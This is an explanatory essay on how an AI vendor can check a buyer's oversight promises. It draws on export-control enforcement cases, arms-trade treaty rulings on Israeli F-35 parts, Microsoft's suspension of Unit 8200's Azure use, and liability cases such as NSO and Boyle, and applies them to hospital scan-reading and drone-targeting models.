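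### The customer at an address that didn't exist

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015, the US put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of its work on the TianHe supercomputers, which officials believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was the university under another name.

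The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes what Cadence's staff had seen of their customer, CSCC. Its recorded address, 54 Beiya Road, doesn't exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Technicians installed equipment there, and one called it a "military based campus". A regional vice president told a more senior colleague that CSCC was the design arm of the TianHe programme. The colleague replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs." A credit manager could find almost no trace of CSCC.

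In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited user or use was involved. Cadence kept selling to CSCC until September 2020, when Cadence's US lawyers adopted stricter checks, found the red flags and stopped the sales. Cadence then began moving CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a company one employee described as "the same customer".

BIS counted 56 unlawful transactions with CSCC, worth about $45.3 million. According to the Justice Department, Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case and to pay more than $140 million in total, including $95 million to BIS. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) concluded that neither CSCC's letter nor later end-use certificates from Phytium could overcome the red flags.

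The letter was weak evidence because CSCC was vouching for itself, and Cadence's technicians had already been to the campus. An AI vendor could make the same mistake if its sales manager files a hospital's signed pledge of round-the-clock review even though its installation engineer has noticed that the review room is empty at night.

### What official checks find

Governments also check on buyers in person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before the goods were shipped, so about 97% could reveal a problem but not prevent the delivery.

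The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. Inspectors rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. They couldn't complete the other 94, in some cases because they couldn't find the buyer or the buyer didn't cooperate.

The State Department runs a similar programme for military exports, called Blue Lantern. It closed more than 350 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and rated 27% unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The year before, it rated more than a third unfavourable. The most common reason for an unfavourable rating in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 9 cases, officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed.

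The two programmes' results are closer than they look, because Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable while Commerce counts it as unverified. Commerce's two unsatisfactory categories together make up about 20% of its checks. Neither figure shows how often buyers lie in general, since officials deliberately pick risky transactions, but both show that an ordinary-looking assurance often fails when someone tries to confirm it. Governments can break their promises too. As of February 2025, the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign recipients of US weapons and services, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

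The Commerce audit also found that officials check less than 1% of exported items a year and don't always act on what they find. They failed to put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on an internal watch list, and took almost two years to add one of the others. For 7 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined, staff couldn't find any supporting documents, not even the inspector's trip report. A vendor with a right to audit the hospital could likewise waste that right by filing bad results without responding to them.

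### Chips that ended up elsewhere

Smugglers can also deceive an inspector who visits in person. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The servers contained AI chips that need a licence for export to China. According to CFO Dive, the indictment alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's compliance team to inspect. To pass a Commerce Department inspection, they allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers between boxes. The Justice Department said servers worth more than half a billion dollars went to China in April and early May 2025 alone, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported.

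The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is less clear. US officials inspected it in person in June 2025 (CNA, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). US authorities say Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, stopped selling to it that month (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026).

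Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

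Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them, and that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting any. He told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the diversion happened further down the supply chain. He said the people at the end of that chain were "not my customers", so it was hard to know who they were. After the hearing, Nvidia said he had made clear that it complied with export control laws. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also quoted a Justice Department official as saying the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

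Huang's statement is about what the company believed, but the legal definition of knowledge also covers red flags a company disregarded. In a private interview with House committees two days earlier, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Those answers don't settle what Nvidia knew, because other employees' knowledge could count too.

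A buyer can also break the rules without moving any chips, by giving others remote access to them. An inspector who only checked that the chips were still in the data centre would not detect this. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

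### From export rules to an oversight pledge

Export controls are a useful example for the hospital's vendor, but they are designed to keep a product from the wrong people and uses, not to check whether it works. The hospital could keep the model on its own premises, use it only for emergency scans and tell the vendor the truth about everything, and its reviewers could still catch only 39% of the missed findings. The vendor needs the trial with planted scans to find that out.

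What exporters can teach the vendor is how to check whether a buyer will do what it says. Before delivery, the vendor could ask for evidence of each part of the pledge:

| Part of the pledge | Evidence to ask for | Red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Names and qualifications, including stand-ins | "A radiologist will be available" |
| Staffing | A rota of review hours, including nights and weekends | The same doctors are treating patients at those times |
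| Authority | A written rule that one doctor's suspicion keeps the patient in hospital | A manager has to approve each disagreement |
| Logs | Who opened each scan, when, for how long, and what they decided | Doctors share one login |
| Audit rights | Permission to read logs, interview reviewers and plant scans unannounced | Inspections only by appointment |
| Test results | The catch rate in the trial, for each shift | The hospital wants to skip the trial |

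Some red flags for exports apply to AI sales almost unchanged. A hospital that declines the vendor's training may not intend to use the reviewers it has named. A manager who wants the model running by Monday but can't explain what a 4% miss rate means is like the export buyer who doesn't know how the product performs.

Suppose the hospital says two doctors will spend 3,400 hours a year on review, or just over two minutes for each of the 95,200 cleared scans. But its rota shows both doctors working in the emergency department for half of those hours. That is a red flag, because it would leave only about one minute for each scan. The hospital might explain that the rota is out of date and send a new one, which the vendor can confirm with the two doctors. If the hospital only repeats that review will be adequate, the vendor has learned nothing new and should stop there.

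After delivery, the vendor can check a sample of the logs. If it picks 300 cleared scans at random and finds a recorded review for all of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the hospital skips review of fewer than 1%. At 1%, the hospital would skip about 950 scans a year, with about two missed findings among them. But a log entry can be misleading, just as a label on a dummy server can, so the vendor should also plant scans without notice. BIS's specialists notify foreign governments or companies before checks. That may be unavoidable abroad, but it gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

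Rotas and logs create the same legal risk as the vendor's own test records, because a patient's lawyer can ask why the vendor didn't act on them. A vendor that demands audit rights and never uses them runs the greatest risk. The vendor should therefore collect only records that someone on its staff has time to read and authority to act on.

### Dangers found after delivery

The vendor's legal duties don't end when the hospital switches the model on. Section 10 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement requires a seller to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions have to hold:

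- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk.
- It can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

*Comstock v. General Motors*, a Michigan case from 1959, is an early example. General Motors learned that the brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair them but didn't warn the owners. When one owner's brakes failed, he took the car to a dealer and explained the problem. A mechanic forgot about the brakes, drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. The state's highest court held that General Motors should have warned owners once it knew of the defect, and that the mechanic's forgetfulness didn't necessarily excuse the company. A court could reach a similar conclusion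 about a vendor that knew of a weakness its reviewers failed to catch.

A seller may be unable to find the current owners of old machinery. A vendor that runs its model in the cloud knows every customer and can reach them all within minutes, so it would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical. US courts rarely require a manufacturer to recall or improve a product already in use unless a regulator has ordered it. They might expect more of a company that can change every copy at once, but they have had little opportunity to decide this.

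EU law is more explicit. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to collect performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan, and report any serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The buyer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. For a scan reader, medical-device law already requires monitoring and incident reports, with the same 10-day limit when someone has died. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, but loses it if the cause was an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control.

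The hospital's vendor also has to monitor the reviewers. Suppose a retest after three months shows that their catch rate has fallen from 87.5% to 60%. At that rate, the number of patients sent home with a dangerous finding would rise from 25 to 80 a year. The vendor should tell the hospital immediately, but switching the whole model off overnight could make things worse, because the hospital may have moved its radiologists to other work and patients could wait hours for a reading. The contract should allow a partial suspension, in which the model still moves urgent scans to the front of the queue but no longer marks any scan as clear.

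The vendor should also test that a suspension works. Cadence had procedures for cutting off customers that joined the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let three of them, including Huawei, keep downloading software. Most of the downloads were unusable because Cadence didn't send the keys to unlock them. An AI vendor should likewise put its control at the point of use, so that a suspended buyer can't keep clearing scans with an old copy of the model.

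### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their sources said that the archive held millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank, and that intelligence officers had used it to help choose targets for air strikes.

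Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after employees protested its work for the Israeli military, the company said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, it opened a second review with outside lawyers.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry. Smith said the company's privacy commitments had kept the reviewers from opening the customer's files, so they had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal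 documents and emails.

The case is good evidence that a vendor can enforce a restriction against a powerful buyer after delivery. Microsoft did so without cancelling its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity services. The case also shows that a vendor can find possible signs of misuse without reading a customer's data, by looking at the amount of storage, its location and the services in use. The hospital's vendor could similarly count reviews and measure how long they take without opening any patient's scan.

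The suspension did much less to protect the people recorded. Journalists discovered the use, apparently years after it began, although Microsoft had held many of the relevant records all along. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before the suspension. A buyer that can move its data elsewhere may be able to carry on without its original supplier.

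Microsoft was dealing with misuse, so turning the service off was an obvious remedy. A vendor whose product is unreliable even when used honestly has more options, such as more reviewers or a safer setting, but it needs more detailed information to choose between them. A vendor might discover a surveillance archive from storage bills, but it would need other information to learn that a radiologist is tired.

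### When the vendor can't see the use

Suppose the hospital wants to run the model on its own servers, with no connection to the vendor. It may have a good reason, such as protecting patient records. The vendor then loses most of the methods described above. It can't count reviews, notice that doctors approve scans in four seconds, or see that the hospital has started using the model on children. It can plant scans only with the hospital's help. If it discovers a new weakness, it can send a warning or an update, but it can't tell whether anyone has installed the update or shut the model down remotely. Anthropic has a similar lack of visibility into how the military uses its models.

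Suppose the catch rate falls from 87.5% to 50% just after delivery. The number of patients sent home with a dangerous finding rises from 25 a year to 100. A vendor that retests every three months would discover the drop after about 19 additional patients had gone home. If nobody retested for three years, 225 additional patients would have gone home.

The contract or the software's design can restore some of the visibility. The hospital could keep tamper-evident logs for an independent auditor, who would report only totals to the vendor. The software could stop marking scans as clear unless the hospital renews its licence every three months by sending in new test results. Nvidia has developed a comparable tool for chips, Fleet Intelligence, to help verify where they are and who has them. But Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it, and the hospital might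 refuse these checks too.

If the buyer does refuse, the vendor should ask for more before delivery, because it will have little chance to correct a mistake later. It could require a catch rate of 95% in the trial instead of 87.5%, so that the reviewers can get somewhat worse before too many patients are at risk. It should also record who wanted the arrangement and why. A vendor has a reasonable explanation for what it couldn't see if it accepted a hospital's privacy rules and paid for an independent auditor, but not if it chose an offline installation to avoid seeing the logs.

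## Recognise when no assurance is enough: rules of the arms trade

Unlike a vendor, which can suspend its model if it discovers a failing review, a government can't take back bombs it has delivered. It has to decide before delivery how much the recipient's promises are worth. The law on arms transfers sometimes requires it to give those promises no weight and refuse the transfer, whatever the recipient is willing to sign.

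### The Arms Trade Treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, and the treaty took effect in December 2014, according to the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat. It covers conventional weapons, from rifles to warplanes, and their ammunition and parts. The main tests are in Articles 6 and 7. SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that an exporting state applies Article 7 only if Article 6 doesn't prohibit the transfer.

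Under Article 6, a state may not allow a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its obligations under another treaty. It also may not allow a transfer if it knows, when authorising it, that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, such as attacks directed at civilians. An assurance doesn't lift these prohibitions. It might persuade a state that the crime won't happen, but a state that still knows the arms would be used for the crime must refuse.

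The treaty doesn't define knowledge. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns on the arms trade, argues that Article 6 implicitly requires a risk assessment, although only Article 7 mentions one. It adds that the duty falls on the state as a whole, so licensing officials must gather all the relevant information reasonably available to the state, including UN reports on violations in particular countries. On that view, an official couldn't claim not to know about a report held by another ministry.

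Article 7 applies to the remaining exports and has three steps:

1. The state assesses whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine it, and whether someone could use them for serious violations of human rights law or of humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), for terrorism or for organised crime.
2. It considers measures that could reduce these risks, such as confidence-building measures or programmes agreed with the importing state.
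3. It refuses the export if an "overriding risk" of any of the harmful consequences remains.

Assurances become relevant at the second step. The treaty's examples of risk-reducing measures don't include assurances, but states commonly treat them as such measures. An assurance therefore counts only to the extent that it lowers the risk.

States disagree about what makes a risk "overriding". Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse an export if one of the listed harms was more likely than not, even after mitigation. New Zealand said it would refuse whenever the risk was substantial. Other states think "overriding" lets them weigh the risk against the sale's benefits for peace and security.

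The EU's 2008 common position on arms exports leaves less room for weighing. Member states must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. The violation doesn't have to be likely, since the rule requires only a clear risk that it *might* happen. A member state may consider its own security and that of its allies, but this can't affect how it applies the humanitarian test.

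A fixed limit and a weighing test can lead to different decisions. If the model with a weak review would miss 140 of the hospital's dangerous findings a year, and the hospital's doctors alone would miss 300, a vendor that weighs harm against benefit would sell, but one with a fixed limit of 25 would refuse. Either policy is defensible if the vendor chooses it before testing.

All these duties fall on states. In the preamble to the *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2023), states accept the primary responsibility for setting up and running their own control systems. A manufacturer can't breach the treaty, though it can break the national law that requires it to have a licence.

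Several major exporters aren't parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States, which supplies roughly two-fifths of global exports of major arms, signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it didn't intend to. Russia never signed, and Israel signed without ratifying. China joined in 2020.

### Promises that the US judged credible

For about a year, the United States had its own policy on assurances. In February 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20, which required countries receiving US weapons to give "credible and reliable" written assurances. Each country had to promise to follow international humanitarian law when using the weapons and not to arbitrarily obstruct US-supported humanitarian aid. Seven countries in active conflicts, including Israel and Ukraine, had until late March to provide them. The US would pause deliveries to any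 country that missed its deadline.

All seven provided assurances, and the State Department then had to decide whether to believe them. Reuters reported in April 2024 that four State Department bureaus had told the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that Israel's assurances were neither credible nor reliable. Another bureau warned that suspending weapons would limit Israel's ability to meet threats from outside its airspace.

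In May the administration reported to Congress that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used US weapons in instances inconsistent with its obligations under humanitarian law or with best practice for reducing civilian harm. It also said it couldn't verify whether US weapons had been involved in particular incidents, because Israel hadn't shared complete information. It still found all seven countries' assurances credible and reliable enough for deliveries to continue.

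There was some support for that conclusion. Israel had its own legal procedures and open investigations, and its enemy operated from civilian buildings, which made individual strikes hard to judge from outside. But it is difficult to call a promise reliable when the recipient has probably already broken it. The government that had made the promise also held much of the missing information. An unexplained red flag would have held up a company's dual-use export, but here the lack of evidence favoured the recipient.

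The policy also gave officials only one strong response to unreliable assurances, which was to pause deliveries. In Israel's case, that would have meant pausing deliveries to a close ally in the middle of a war. Similarly, a vendor whose only remedy for a broken oversight pledge is to cancel its largest contract will probably find reasons to believe the buyer.

The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. Critics had considered it redundant, because US statutes already place restrictions on military aid to forces that commit gross human rights violations and to governments that block US humanitarian aid. Those statutes remain in force, but the rescission ended the duty to collect written assurances and report on them.

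### Dutch parts for the F-35

The F-35 is a fighter jet that eight partner nations produce and maintain together. Israel isn't a partner, but it buys the jet and gets spare parts from the same supply network as everyone else. Campaigners in the Netherlands and Britain went to court to stop those parts from reaching Israel.

The Dutch government granted a permanent licence for F-35 parts in 2016. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the trade minister reassessed the licence and let the exports continue. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. They lost at first, but in February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the state to stop the exports. The minister then excluded Israel from the licence and appealed.

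On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) replaced that order with a narrower one. The court's own summary, *Supreme Court* (2025), explains that judges must be very restrained in matters of security and foreign policy, so the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. But the minister had to apply the right test. Dutch law incorporates the obligations in the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU common position, so the exports couldn't continue if the minister found a clear risk. The court gave the government six weeks to reassess.

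A ceasefire began in Gaza a week later. The Dutch government decided that one month was too short to judge whether it would last, as set out in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament of 14 November. The government kept Israel excluded and promised to reassess again within six months. It did so in mid-May 2026, kept the exclusion and scheduled another review within six months, according to its *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

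The government had fought the ban for more than a year and a half. After the ruling, ministers de Vries and van Weel told parliament that allies might see the Netherlands as a less reliable partner, but they accepted that this concern was separate from the reassessment. The claimants argued that Israel's conduct had made the risk obvious by November 2023 and that the export rules exist to keep Dutch parts out of war crimes. In PAX's *Crucial victory*, their lawyer said the government had shown no willingness to respect those rules until a court forced it to.

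According to *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a Dutch law article, the Supreme Court held that neither the treaty nor the EU position obliges a state to reassess this kind of licence when circumstances change. The criteria apply only if the state chooses to reassess. The ruling therefore gives ministers an incentive to leave old licences alone, and only the more conscientious ones have to apply the criteria. An AI vendor would create the same problem if its policy stopped sales after a failed retest but did not require retests.

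The appeal court had said that if a wider regional war broke out, the state could in principle license parts for Israel again, on condition that Israel didn't use its F-35s in Gaza. After Iran attacked Israel, the Dutch government was convinced that such a war had begun. But the same spare part works on flights to Iran and to Gaza, so only Israel's promise would have kept the parts from being used in Gaza. The government kept Israel excluded in both later reassessments.

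The exclusion also does not cover parts that go from the Netherlands to other countries. PAX specifies that no Dutch parts have gone to Israel *directly* since February 2024.

### The British exception

Britain applies nearly the same test as the EU. In September 2024, its government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law and that there was a clear risk it might use British equipment for serious violations in Gaza. The government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences. It exempted F-35 parts sent to the global pool of spares, even though Israel could draw on that pool.

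The defence secretary had advised that Britain couldn't cut off Israel alone without disrupting the whole programme, and that even a brief disruption would have a "profound impact on international peace and security". Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption, arguing that supplying the parts violated the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention.

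In June 2025, the High Court refused to let the claim proceed. It said the minister had faced a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the F-35 programme, according to Arab News' *Palestinian NGO cannot appeal UK court ruling over F-35 parts to Israel*. The court accepted there was no realistic chance of persuading every partner nation to stop supplying Israel. It also reasoned that the exemption hadn't created the grave risk to life in Gaza, and that suspending British parts wouldn't remove it.

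In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal. Parliament hasn't made the three treaties part of domestic law, so British courts generally can't enforce them. The government's export criteria refer to the Arms Trade Treaty, and Al-Haq hoped to use that reference to bring the treaty before the court. But according to the Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025), the High Court had found that the minister made the exemption outside those criteria, as the policy allows in specific cases.

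GLAN, a legal group that worked on the case, stresses in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the judges found only that the question wasn't theirs to decide, not that the exemption was compatible with humanitarian law. The Campaign Against Arms Trade objected, in *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences*, that the government can name no limit to the crimes it would tolerate before it stopped the supply. That is a serious weakness even if one accepts the minister's reasons, because an exception with no limit gives the recipient no reason to behave better.

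Britain has since become stricter about almost everything else. Eichner (2026) reported in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* that it had suspended or refused more than 80 licences by late September 2026. Under what the minister Stephen Doughty called a "double lock", officials now also check whether an export would make a material contribution to Israel's unlawful occupation of Palestinian territory, according to UK Parliament's *Israel* (2026), and Doughty promised to refuse any that would. The exemption for the F-35 pool largely remains. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, suggested marking British parts as not intended for Israel's aircraft, as she said the Dutch do.

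The two governments applied almost identical criteria to the same aircraft. Their results differ mainly because Dutch law binds the minister to the criteria, while the British policy allows exceptions. A vendor that sets a minimum catch rate must similarly decide whether to allow exceptions. If a sales director can waive the minimum for important customers, the vendor should expect those customers to ask for a waiver.

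### Why a licence doesn't replace a company's own checks

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists independently of what governments do and goes beyond obeying national law. A manufacturer with an export licence therefore still has to decide whether it should export, even if it feels that the state was better qualified to make that decision.

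The company is expected to find out how its products could harm people, act on what it learns, check whether its actions work, and report on them. If a customer is likely to cause the harm, the company should use whatever leverage it has. If it has none and can't get any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that ending it would do.

The principles aren't binding, and arms companies have not always followed them. In 2019 Amnesty International asked 22 of these companies how they check the human rights effects of their sales. Most didn't answer, and Amnesty found none of the replies adequate. Some companies said these decisions were up to the state that licensed the sales.

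There is a serious argument for leaving export decisions to governments. A government has embassies and intelligence services, while a manufacturer may know little about a foreign army's conduct. Elected ministers, not sales managers, should also make foreign policy. The EU partly accepts this reasoning. Its 2024 directive on corporate due diligence doesn't require a company's checks to cover the distribution of a controlled product once a state has authorised its export.

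But a manufacturer often knows things the state doesn't, especially if its engineers maintain the equipment after delivery. This matters even more for AI, because an export official may be a good judge of a foreign ministry's record but is unlikely to know how often a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier unless the vendor reports it. If the vendor relies on the licence and the official relies on the vendor, nobody has judged whether the system works.

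### Two chemical suppliers

Criminal law imposes a much narrower duty on sellers. The best-known cases concern men who sold chemicals to governments.

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that supplied Zyklon B, a poison gas normally used to kill lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. When a British military court tried Tesch in March 1946, he said he had believed the gas was for disinfection. The court's legal adviser told the judges they had to be sure that the SS had used the gas to kill Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people.

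The dispute was mainly over the last fact. Former employees testified about what Tesch had said or written after business trips. The court convicted him and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the British hanged both men that May. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, because there was no evidence that he could have influenced the supply.

The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in the textile industry and to make mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles, but a Dutch appeal court found in 2007 that he knew it would become mustard gas and was aware that Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events. The court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 and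 set the sentence at 16 and a half years.

He was not convicted of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors couldn't prove that he knew Iraq's leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. A seller has to know about the particular crime, and knowing that a customer is brutal or that a product is dangerous isn't enough. Some courts may require more than knowledge. The statute of the International Criminal Court refers to someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and few sellers have that purpose, since most only want the money.

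Both men sold products with innocent uses to state customers, and neither fact protected them. But these are extreme cases, so they give an ordinary vendor little idea of where criminal liability begins.

### The spyware vendor and its government customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that takes over a target's phone. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA court bars NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, NSO says it sells only to vetted and legitimate police and intelligence agencies. In 2019 the messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in California over attacks on about 1,400 phones and other devices. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of targeting journalists, lawyers and human rights activists.

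In its defence, NSO argued that it shared the immunity of its foreign government customers, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. NSO also said that its customers, not the company, operated Pegasus. WhatsApp cited testimony from NSO's staff to reply that a customer only had to enter a phone number and the system did the rest.

Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, after finding "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*.

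The punitive award was about 376 times the compensation. That October, Hamilton reduced it to nine times, or about $4 million. She thought courts had dealt with too few cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", as Scroll's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users* reported.

Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which may matter more than the damages. NSO had warned that an injunction could "force it out of business", according to SecurityWeek (2025). Hamilton declined to extend the order to Facebook, Instagram and Threads because she couldn't tell whether NSO was doing similar harm there. NSO appealed against the findings on liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The institute and other civil society groups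 filed briefs in the case in May 2026.

If the judgment survives, it will be a warning to vendors that run a system on a buyer's behalf. WhatsApp wasn't a party to any agreement between NSO and its customers, and NSO's vetting of those customers was no defence to the claim. But the court held NSO liable for its own part in breaking into WhatsApp's service, which was unlawful in itself. It didn't hold that a vendor is responsible for everything a government does with a lawful product.

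### Where the comparison with AI fails

In nearly all these cases, somebody intended the harm or was willing to break the law, so the central question was what the buyer would choose to do. An unready AI system can harm people even when its user is honest and trying to avoid harm.

Suppose a defence ministry wants a model that identifies military vehicles in drone footage, and promises in writing to attack only military targets. The drones see 10,000 civilian vehicles a year, and the model wrongly labels 1% of them, or 100, as military. An officer checks each vehicle labelled military and catches 60 of these mistakes. Even if the ministry has an excellent human rights record and intends to keep its promise, 40 civilian vehicles a year will still be labelled as military after the officer's check. Under the tests in the Arms Trade Treaty, a state might approve the sale because it trusts the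 ministry, but the vendor needs to know what share of the model's mistakes the officer catches.

The vendor has less excuse than an arms exporter for relying on a letter, because it can measure this risk. It can test the officer with planted errors, whereas no test could have shown the Dutch government how Israel would use its aircraft the next year.

The vendor's knowledge also differs from Tesch's or van Anraat's, because it can be almost certain that mistakes will happen without knowing of any planned crime. Attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if the attacker intends to hit them, so an officer who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may not have committed a crime that the vendor could have assisted. (Humanitarian law does prohibit weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, but a model would have to be very unreliable to fall under that rule.) The vendor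 is more likely to face claims for negligence or a defective design.

Some buyers would present both problems. A police force that wants to arrest protesters could use a face-matching system's false matches as an excuse and blame the software. The vendor therefore has to examine the force's record as well as the system's error rate. If the record is bad, improving the model won't solve the problem, because more accurate matches would only help the force find the people it wants to arrest.

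## Deal with a government that accepts the risk

US law sometimes protects companies that supply the military from lawsuits, so a vendor with an unready model might consider a government the safest buyer. But the protection depends less on whether the government is willing to accept a risk than on who chose the dangerous design. The leading case is about the design of a helicopter's escape hatch.

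### The hatch that opened outwards

In April 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so the water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

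1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in the equipment's use that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

Justice Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against combat performance, and that Congress had protected the government from lawsuits over such choices. If juries could hold contractors liable for the same choices, contractors would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. He included the duty to warn because contractors would otherwise have reason to keep quiet about risks, since a warning might lose them the contract and silence would bring no liability. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that contractors had asked Congress for this protection and Congress hadn't granted it.

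### A general-purpose model and the three conditions

Suppose the US Department of War buys the drone-footage model that mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles as military. The reviewing officer misses 40 of these errors a year. During a live-fire exercise in Nevada, soldiers fire at one of those 40 vehicles, and the injured driver sues the vendor.

The vendor will probably have the most trouble with the specifications. Scalia discussed an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, whose hatches happen to open outwards. He thought the government had no significant interest in that feature, so the manufacturer would stay liable under state law. An official who orders a general-purpose AI model by name likewise hasn't chosen its training data or specified how it should distinguish trucks from troop carriers. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't provide those specifications, because it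 describes what the buyer may do with the model and not how the vendor should build it.

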